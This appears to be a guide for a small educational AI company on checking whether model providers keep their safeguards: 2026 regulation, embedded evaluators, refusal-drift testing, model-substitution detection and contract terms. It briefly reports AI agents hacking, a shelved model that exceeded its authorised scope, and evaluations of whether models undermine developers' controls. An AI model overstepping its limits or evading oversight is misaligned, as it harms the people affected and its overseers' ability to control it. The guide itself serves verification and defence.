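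In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria, so the office may learn things that customers never see. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the Act's arrangements are adequate, because they think the Act leaves providers a lot of discretion, divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, and needs technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. They wrote about AI agents, but a shortage of experts would weaken any check on a provider.

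Older laws may matter more than the new ones. Bonta's suit relies on California's rules against public nuisances and against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit treats OpenAI's safety promises as claims to the public that can be deceptive, like a false claim about a car's brakes. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that one breach of SB 53 can cost. But the state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits from the alleged violations.

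A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no framework reveals, though this takes time. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If a state attorney general has had this much trouble getting records, the homework company is unlikely to get a full answer to a questionnaire.

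At least eight states have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. These cases concern the consumer app, not the API the homework company would use, but they are closer to the company's worries than anything in a safety framework. If the states win, loosening a self-harm safeguard will probably become more expensive for every provider, regardless of its principles.

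### Evaluators inside the companies

Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. Checking requires looking inside the company, but until recently outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this approach misses risks that arise while a company is still using a model internally, which may include some of the worst. It also misses risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

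A builder judging whether a provider will defend its safeguards would also look at its procedures. Testing a model can't show who may switch off a classifier, whose approval they need, or how often the sales department has asked for it to be switched off. An evaluator who works on site and can talk to the staff might find out.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

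Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

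Anthropic can ask for cuts only in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR may object to a cut in public, and that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

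METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. A builder who reads that "independent experts" reviewed a model should find out which level of access they had.

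OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

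- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, an AI research lab, has staff on site for six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
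- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Critics think the access OpenAI gives its assessors falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other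 employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI are also tighter than METR's at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't meet the pledge.

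OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research describe the limits of its own work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. This may be worth as much to a builder as the findings themselves, because it lets a reader tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

METR's earlier work with Anthropic gives an idea of what such a review contains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark conclusions that rest on evidence the public can't see, so readers can tell where they have to trust METR.

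Evaluators also need to be independent, which depends partly on who pays them. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner, since the two had set up a joint group in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. OpenAI's arrangement raises a similar concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

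Outside evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

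| Measure | What outsiders can check | Who can check it | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A large developer's framework, its changes and the reasons | Anyone can read them; the attorney general can seek fines | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety protocols and serious incidents | Anyone can read the protocols; the state receives the incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
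| EU code of practice | Signatories' frameworks | The EU AI Office | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Whether a signatory has appointed an outside evaluator | Anyone, if the company announces it; nobody can enforce it | 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, which publishes without approval | 15 October 2026 |
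| OpenAI's four assessments | Selected claims about alignment and monitoring | The assessors, with limits on what they publish | 16 November 2026 |

None of the work at OpenAI targets the self-harm, sexual content or drug safeguards that pupils rely on. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader, but METR concentrates on the risks of the most advanced models, so it is unlikely to spend time on a homework assistant.

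Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. The homework company could still use this method by asking its provider to have an outsider check a claim such as "no customer's exemption has changed the default self-harm safeguards in the past year". The provider may refuse a small customer, but its response to such a narrow request is some evidence of how willing it is to defend its safeguards.

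### Anthropic's two decisions in one week

The strongest evidence that a provider will defend its safeguards is that it has done so at a loss to itself, but outsiders seldom see this happen. Anthropic gave such evidence in late February 2026, in the same week as a decision that seems to point the other way. On 24 February, it replaced its pledge to pause. Two days later, it refused to drop its contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cut it off the next day. TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* treats the two decisions as one story about vendors whose safety policies can shift with politics.

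The refusal has at least three possible explanations:

1. Principle. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years, and it knew of the threatened penalty before it refused.
2. Reputation. Some companies choose Claude because they trust Anthropic on safety. TechTarget quotes an analyst, Dion Hinchliffe, who says that chief information officers want vendors with "durable governance principles, even under political pressure". A public refusal advertises exactly that.
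3. Legal exposure. Anthropic might have feared claims if Claude helped to kill the wrong people. This explains the refusal least well, because the department asked only for lawful uses.

The same explanations fit the rewritten pledge less evenly. Anthropic justified the rewrite on principle, arguing that a pause by one careful company would leave the field to careless ones. Reputation explains little, because the rewrite drew criticism, unless Anthropic expected to look even worse by breaking the pledge later. The timing is consistent with legal exposure, since SB 53 had made frameworks enforceable less than eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic had already published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and gave other reasons for the rewrite, and nothing public shows that the law played a part.

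It matters to a builder whether a provider defends its safeguards on principle or to protect its reputation. A provider protecting its reputation will defend the safeguards that make headlines, but one acting on principle should also defend those that get almost no public attention, such as the threshold of a self-harm classifier.

If the homework company still wanted a single number, it could update twice. The refusal raises its confidence that the provider is firm from 50% to 86%. If 30% of firm providers and 70% of yielding ones would have dropped a pledge like the one on pausing, its confidence then falls to 72%. These shares are illustrative, like the earlier ones, and the result deserves little weight because the calculation treats firmness as one trait of a whole company. Anthropic's conduct that week suggests otherwise, since it held out against a customer's demand but gave way on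 a rule that would have put it at a greater disadvantage the less cautious its rivals were. A builder would do better to keep a separate estimate for each safeguard and each kind of pressure.

### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

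OpenAI may have withheld the model because it found it dangerous. But the decision came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have badly hurt its reputation. Bonta had also announced an investigation of OpenAI that month, so releasing a model with a known tendency to overstep would have strengthened the state's case. The decision could also have been commercial, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

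OpenAI also seems to have given up less by holding the model back than Anthropic did by refusing. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and by the end of November approved customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra. If, again as an illustration, 80% of firm providers and 50% of yielding ones would have held the model back, confidence that OpenAI is firm rises from 50% to about 62%.

That 62% applies to one kind of decision. No customer had asked OpenAI to remove a safeguard, so the episode is stronger evidence that OpenAI will delay a product than that it would resist a buyer. Outsiders also can't tell how strict the standard was, because they know about the model OpenAI held back but not how close its released models came to the same result.

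### Where verification runs out

Outsiders cannot fully check some agreements. OpenAI published selected passages of its contract with the Department of War, but the public cannot see whether its classifiers have ever blocked a request on the classified service, or whether OpenAI relaxed them afterwards. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's limits came out because Anthropic and the department went to court, and a provider that had quietly agreed to everything would have left no such record.

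Firmness on one safeguard is also weak evidence about another. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the providers that are firm about weapons are also firm about self-harm filters, and that 40% of the rest are. The homework company would start out 55% confident that its provider is firm about the self-harm filter. After the costly refusal over weapons, that confidence would rise to only about 66%, although its confidence about weapons would have risen to 86%. Bypass tests have the same weakness, since a model can withstand hours of expert attempts on biology and fail within minutes on other subjects.

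Evidence about a provider's leaders stops being reliable when those leaders leave. Amodei argued Anthropic's case to the department in his own emails, and a successor might have settled. Ownership can change too. SaferAI scored xAI's framework, but xAI's models now come from SpaceXAI. Even before that change, xAI had removed specific danger thresholds between the draft and final versions of its framework. The company should date each piece of evidence it collects and reconsider all of it when a provider gets a new owner or chief executive.

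A provider's willingness to defend its safeguards does not protect them against a binding order. In February the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. If it had done so and the courts had allowed it, the product would have been the same whether or not the provider had resisted. In June Anthropic publicly disputed the order on Fable 5 but still switched the model off within hours.

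## Tests a builder can run and repeat on its own deployment

The homework company has to run its own tests of the safeguards that pupils need, because the evaluators now working inside AI companies are not examining them. It can measure whether the assistant still declines the requests it declined last month, though it can't find out why a safeguard changed.

### The procedure

1. List the safeguards the product needs, and describe the right response for each. "Refuse" is often too crude. For self-harm, the company wants the assistant to withhold methods and also tell the pupil where to get help.
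2. Write prohibited requests for each safeguard, in the language pupils really use, with spelling mistakes, second attempts after a refusal and photos of worksheets. Leave out any request for sexual material involving children, because the answer itself could be illegal.
3. Write a harmless look-alike for each prohibited request.
4. Fix the settings and write them down: the model's exact version name, the system prompt, the filters, the reasoning level and the fallback model.
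5. Send the requests through the channel pupils use, with the same platform, agent and filters, and not through the platform's test window.
6. Grade each result as answered, partly answered, refused by the model, blocked by a filter, or failed with an error. Note which model replied, in case it was the fallback.
7. Store the requests, answers, grades, settings and date. Some of the answers will be harmful, so few people should have access.
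8. Repeat the test every month, after every notice of change from the provider or platform, and after the company's own changes.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, one fixed and one new. The fixed set lets the company compare results from month to month. But a company that keeps adjusting its filter until the fixed set passes may end up with one that recognises little else, and only new requests will reveal this. If pupils discover a bypass, the company should block it and then add it to the fixed set, to detect whether a later update lets it work again.

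### Why the test needs harmless look-alikes

Harmless questions that sound dangerous show whether the assistant also blocks legitimate requests. The paired requests in *Fortress* test this, and *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

The best look-alikes differ from the prohibited request in one respect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 prompts, and it creates some of the unsafe ones by removing the detail that made a safe prompt safe. The homework company could ask how Friar Laurence's potion makes Juliet seem dead, and then ask which real drug would do the same to a classmate. If the assistant answers the first and declines the second, it is responding to the request's purpose, whereas a filter that reacts to words such as "poison" would block both.

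A single safety score can hide a rise in unnecessary refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts polite refusals as safe, so it reports a separate rate for unnecessary ones. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while both models complied with fewer than 0.12% of harmful requests. A builder who tested only prohibited requests would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

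The same audit found that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families, so switching from Claude to Gemini probably calls for more retesting than moving to the next Claude. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more.

### What 300 requests can show

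Suppose the assistant declines all 300 prohibited requests about self-harm. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. The general formula, for n requests without a failure, is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

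| Requests, all declined | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If pupils send 500 such requests in a year, a 1% failure rate means about five harmful answers. The formula also assumes that the test requests are independent of one another and resemble those pupils send. If the company writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, it has closer to 30 independent requests, and the highest plausible failure rate is nearly 10%.

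To compare two months, the company can calculate a z-score, which shows how large a difference is compared with the difference that chance alone usually produces. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 97% (291 of 300) to 92% (276 of 300):

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p is the refusal rate for both months combined, 94.5%. The z-score is 0.05 ÷ 0.0186, or about 2.7. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 comparisons. With 100 requests each month, the same fall would give a z-score of about 1.6, which would occur by chance far more often.

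The fixed set allows a more precise comparison, because the company can see which outcomes changed. Perhaps the assistant now answers 18 requests that it used to decline and declines three that it used to answer. The net fall is 15, as before, but the evidence is stronger, with a z-score of about 3.3 (15 ÷ √21). *RADE* measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome changed, here 21 of 300, or 7%. A high share isn't necessarily bad, since an update may improve the outcomes, but the company can read the changed answers to check.

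The measure misses any change within a category. If the assistant kept declining every request about self-harm but stopped giving the helpline number, the outcome would still be "refused". *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers as well.

The company should also keep a separate score for each subject. Suppose the 300 requests are split equally between self-harm, sexual content and drugs, and the assistant at first declines 97 in each group. If it later declines only 82 of the drug requests, the overall rate falls from 97% to 92%, which looks like a mild general decline even though one safeguard has become much weaker. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a real change like this, which a single overall score would have missed.

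Tracking more scores produces more false alarms. Three subjects, each with prohibited and harmless requests, give six comparisons a month and 72 a year. If the company investigates every result that would occur by chance one time in 20, it will investigate three or four false alarms a year. A threshold of one in 100 (a z-score of about 2.6) cuts that to fewer than one. The threshold is only for judging whether the refusal rate has changed. If the assistant answers a pupil-style request with a method of self-harm, the company should act on that answer even if the rate is the same as last month.

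### Asking more than once

A model can decline a request and then answer the same request a minute later. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices). Across the four models, the outcome changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

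For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single attempt matched the majority verdict from 20 attempts in 92.5% of cases. The rate was 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen therefore recommends one attempt at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

His results are partly reassuring for the homework company, because requests about self-harm were the most stable, but there were only 15 of them. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Closed models may behave differently. The majority verdict also misses occasional failures, which matter to a school. If the assistant declines a request nine times out of ten, the majority verdict is "refused", but if ten pupils ask, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets an answer. The company should therefore count how often each request gets through. Repeating requests doesn't widen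 the test's coverage, so 300 requests sent five times each still cover only 300 questions.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so most testers have another AI model grade them. Larsen had two models grade the same answers, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, one grader's verdicts varied for 32% of requests and the other's for 27.3%.

Some answers are hard to classify as either refusals or helpful responses. In an example from *SafeSearch* (2025), a user wanted harmless ingredients that would look like a dangerous chemical reaction in a video. The model declined to help imitate dangerous reactions but offered safe alternatives. The grading method counted this as a refusal, though the answer was arguably helpful.

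Small grader error rates matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant declines 291 of 300 requests, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers but also marks 2% of the refusals as harmful. It would flag about 14 answers, eight of them real failures and six false alarms, and the measured refusal rate would be about 95% instead of 97%. A staff member can read 14 answers in a few minutes. Staff should also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed, to find harmful ones it missed.

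The grader can change too, since it is often a closed model that another provider updates. If the score drops, the company should grade last month's stored answers again with today's grader. If those answers now score lower than they did last month, the grader probably changed, not the assistant.

It also helps to measure the noise before anything changes, by running the whole test twice in the same week and counting how many verdicts differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds another check, which is to deliberately weaken a model by a known amount and see whether the test detects the change. The homework company can't retrain a closed model for this, but it can remove the child-safety instructions from a test copy of the assistant. If the score barely moves, either the instructions do little or the test is too insensitive to rely on.

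### Has the model behind the interface changed?

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told several models in their system prompts to claim to be Llama, and most of them generally did. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests to check a model's identity.

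*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for whether two sources are serving the same model. It collects about ten answers per prompt from each source, using at most 25 prompts, and measures how often the answers have the same word in the same place. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably run different models or settings. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed the connection and said no provider saw the results before publication.

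The test can miss a partial switch to a compressed model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Compression of this kind is a common way to cut costs.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for such partial substitution. It scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, allows for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. In tests with 200 requests, it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. A builder needs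 a copy of the advertised model to run the test, so it doesn't work for Claude or GPT.

Two other methods track one endpoint over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its possible first words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they tested on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

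*Token-Efficient Change Detection* describes a test that needs only a model's output text. It searches for very short inputs that leave the model balanced between two first words, so that it sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tips that balance, and one of the two words disappears. Over 23 days, the test found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched Together AI's public record that requests for an older Mistral model now went to an entirely different one. The test needs a model that shows the beginning of its output, and the monitoring covered only cheap endpoints.

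| Method | What the builder needs | Works on a closed model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from two sources or two dates | Yes, against the model's own earlier answers | Under $1 per test |
| *API-TAIL* | A copy of the advertised model and a graphics processor | No | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests |
| Log probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | Only on some endpoints | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
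| Inputs with two nearly tied first words | Visible first word and a low temperature | Yes | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |

The homework company could run the last of these every day for very little money, and run the full refusal test whenever the daily test detects a change. A detected change may not have weakened the safeguards, because new hardware can trigger a signal as well as new training. Safeguards can also weaken without triggering a signal. A one-letter message will never come near a self-harm classifier's threshold, so if the provider raised the threshold, the daily test would probably show nothing and only the refusal test would catch the change.

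A builder that buys access through an unauthorised reseller can't assume that it has the provider's safeguards. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the official services with three "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the official price or regional limits. Performance differed by up to 47.21%, safety behaviour was unpredictable, and 45.83% of the tests meant to identify the model failed.

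### Proof that a filter ran

A school can't see whether the homework company's filter checked a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that can prove it, using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't alter unnoticed. It works in four steps:

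1. The company loads a program containing a publicly available filter into the sealed area, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code.
2. The company's assistant runs under this program, so every request and answer passes through the filter. The assistant's own instructions stay secret.
3. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement with the fingerprint and a code derived from the request and the answer.
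4. The school computes the fingerprint of the public code itself and checks that it matches, that the signature is valid and that the statement belongs to this answer.

Jin and colleagues tried changing the filter's code, the signed statement and the answer, and the check caught every attempt. The sealed area made responses about 34% slower on average, and the computer cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

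Jin and colleagues warn that the proof does not establish safety, because the filter can be wrong. In their experiment, the filter model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe text. A dishonest company could also study the public filter and find wordings that get past it.

The experiment has another gap because the sealed program called Llama Guard over the internet. The proof showed that the program had requested that model at that address, but not which model produced the response. Closing this gap would require running the filter model inside the sealed area too. Cai and colleagues found that a small Llama model run this way on suitable graphics processors lost less than 3% of its throughput under heavy load.

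Anyone relying on this evidence must also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends on the implementation, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints and the hardware maker. The method suits the homework company's own filter much better than its provider's classifiers, because either the provider would have to publish a classifier's code for customers to check the fingerprint, which would help attackers, or customers would have to accept the fingerprint on trust.

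### What the tests leave out

A fixed set of requests shows how the assistant treats ordinary pupils, including rude and persistent ones. It doesn't show how well the assistant resists someone who keeps inventing new attacks, and measuring that requires professional attack testing.

A provider could also treat test requests differently from real ones. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest service could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Nothing suggests that the large providers do this with refusals, but a company can make it harder by writing its own test requests and keeping them private.

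Providers' terms may restrict adversarial testing, and hundreds of requests about self-harm from one account can look like misuse even if they are plainly worded. Before the first run, the company should read the provider's and the platform's terms and ask for written permission that covers the subjects, number of requests and dates. Someone should also watch the account's email during the test in case the platform sends a warning.

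Testing from a separate account protects the live product from a suspension, but that account must have the same settings as the live one. The company should also turn down any testing exemption that comes with fewer safeguards, because it would be testing a version of the assistant that no pupil uses.

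## Contract terms, fallback plans and a worked assessment

A monthly test can show the homework company that a safeguard has weakened, but only a contract can give it the right to an earlier warning, to stay on the old version or to leave without paying. Where the company can't get those rights, it needs its own fallback, such as a filter or a second model.

### Six terms to ask for

Most small builders never negotiate and accept the provider's standard terms by clicking a button or starting to use the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover customers who use its API directly. OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Services Agreement, and the table below describes the May 2025 edition. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that a newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, so a builder should check the current text before relying on a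 clause. A builder who buys through a cloud platform should look for the same six terms in the platform's contract.

| Term | What to ask for | Anthropic's standard terms | OpenAI's standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule of safeguards | The model version, the safeguards and their measured refusal rates on the day of signing | None; Anthropic supplies the service "as is" | None, but the service must broadly match its documentation |
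| Notice of weakening | 30 days before a planned change, a few days after an unplanned one | None for safeguards; 30 days for most changes to the terms | Only for updates that materially reduce functionality |
| Version support | A fixed version for a year and six months' notice of retirement | At least 60 days' notice, in a published policy | Usually at least six months, in a published policy |
| Incident notice | Within three days of a known bypass or classifier failure on the builder's subjects | Reasonable efforts to announce a suspension | Reasonable efforts to announce a suspension |
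| Test reports | Refusal rates by subject, and written permission for the builder's own tests | None | A security audit report, once a year on request |
| Right to leave | Exit without penalty if a safeguard falls below the schedule | At any time, by notice | After notice of reduced functionality, or a serious breach that OpenAI doesn't fix within 30 days |

The other terms depend on the schedule, because nobody can prove that a safeguard has weakened without a record of how strong it was. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends defining the model, its versions and how the vendor updates them in the contract, and seeking measurable commitments on content filters. The homework company could test a commitment that "the model declines at least 97% of the 300 attached requests", but "reasonable safeguards against self-harm content" would be almost useless to it.

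OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, so a customer might have a claim if OpenAI dropped a safeguard described there. But OpenAI can also edit the documentation. A schedule solves this problem too, because the copy attached to the contract stays the same. When US government agencies buy through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic already attaches its service-specific terms to the order as they stood on the start date.

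**Notice of weakening.** OpenAI's clause on reduced functionality probably wouldn't help the homework company. A filter that blocks less lets customers do more, so OpenAI could reasonably say that functionality had increased. A second clause lets customers leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security features as a whole, but those features seem to concern data protection. The customer also has only five business days from the update to act, so a company that tests once a month would usually find out too late.

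Providers have fair reasons not to promise more. They adjust classifiers often, they can't predict the effect on every customer, and announcing a weakness could help attackers. The homework company could avoid these problems by tying its right to leave to its own measurements, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal anything. It could leave if the refusal rate on the requests attached to the contract fell by more than five percentage points in two tests in a row, whatever the cause.

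**Version support.** OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch but can retire the model earlier over security or compliance problems.

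Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers had about six months' notice before it retired Claude 2 in July 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for each of the six retirements announced from December 2025 to November 2026. Anthropic emails only customers who use the model through its own API. Customers on cloud platforms have to check the retirement dates themselves, and Bedrock sets its own dates.

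**The right to leave.** Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, although Anthropic can also end the contract with 30 days' notice. An OpenAI customer has five business days after a notice of reduced functionality to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas confirms this rule in the later edition. Leaving can also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due at once unless the customer leaves for cause. If the homework company left after spending $20,000 of a $60,000 commitment, it could owe the other $40,000. It should avoid a minimum commitment or make sure that its exit right cancels one.

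Neither provider would pay for much of the damage. Both limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic excludes lost contracts and the cost of buying a substitute. If the homework company had paid Anthropic $30,000 and lost a $200,000 school contract after a sudden suspension, it would recover nothing for the contract. Customers must also defend Anthropic against outside claims about use that breaks its usage policy, including use by their own users. If a pupil coaxed harmful material out of the assistant and the parents sued Anthropic, the homework company might have to pay for the defence.

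National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) goes well beyond these standard terms, recommending notice of model updates and safety incidents, a right to run attack tests, and a right to exit after a safety failure. This is advice for customers and doesn't show how often providers agree to such terms. A guide for buyers and suppliers on Mondaq describes more modest market practice, in which suppliers tie performance to documented specifications and disclose known limitations and material changes to the model's architecture. A looser classifier threshold might not count as a material change to the architecture.

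A company with a few hundred schools probably won't get most of this from a large provider. It has a better chance with a reseller, which competes for small customers, and it should use its limited influence to negotiate the schedule and the right to exit. It must also be careful what it promises schools. If it guarantees them 30 days' notice before any safeguard weakens, but its provider promises no notice, it will break its own contract the first time the provider weakens a classifier without warning. It can safely promise to tell schools within two working days if its own tests find a weakness.

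### Why audits stop before the model

According to Loeb & Loeb, a vendor can pass on to its customers only the rights it has, and a vendor that licenses a model often has no right to inspect the company that made it. Vendors may also decline to warrant that the underlying model complies with the law or to take responsibility for its errors.

Providers also have practical reasons to refuse inspections. They can't host thousands of customers, and a customer who examined a classifier closely could learn how to get past it. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer its reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, but give customers no matching right.

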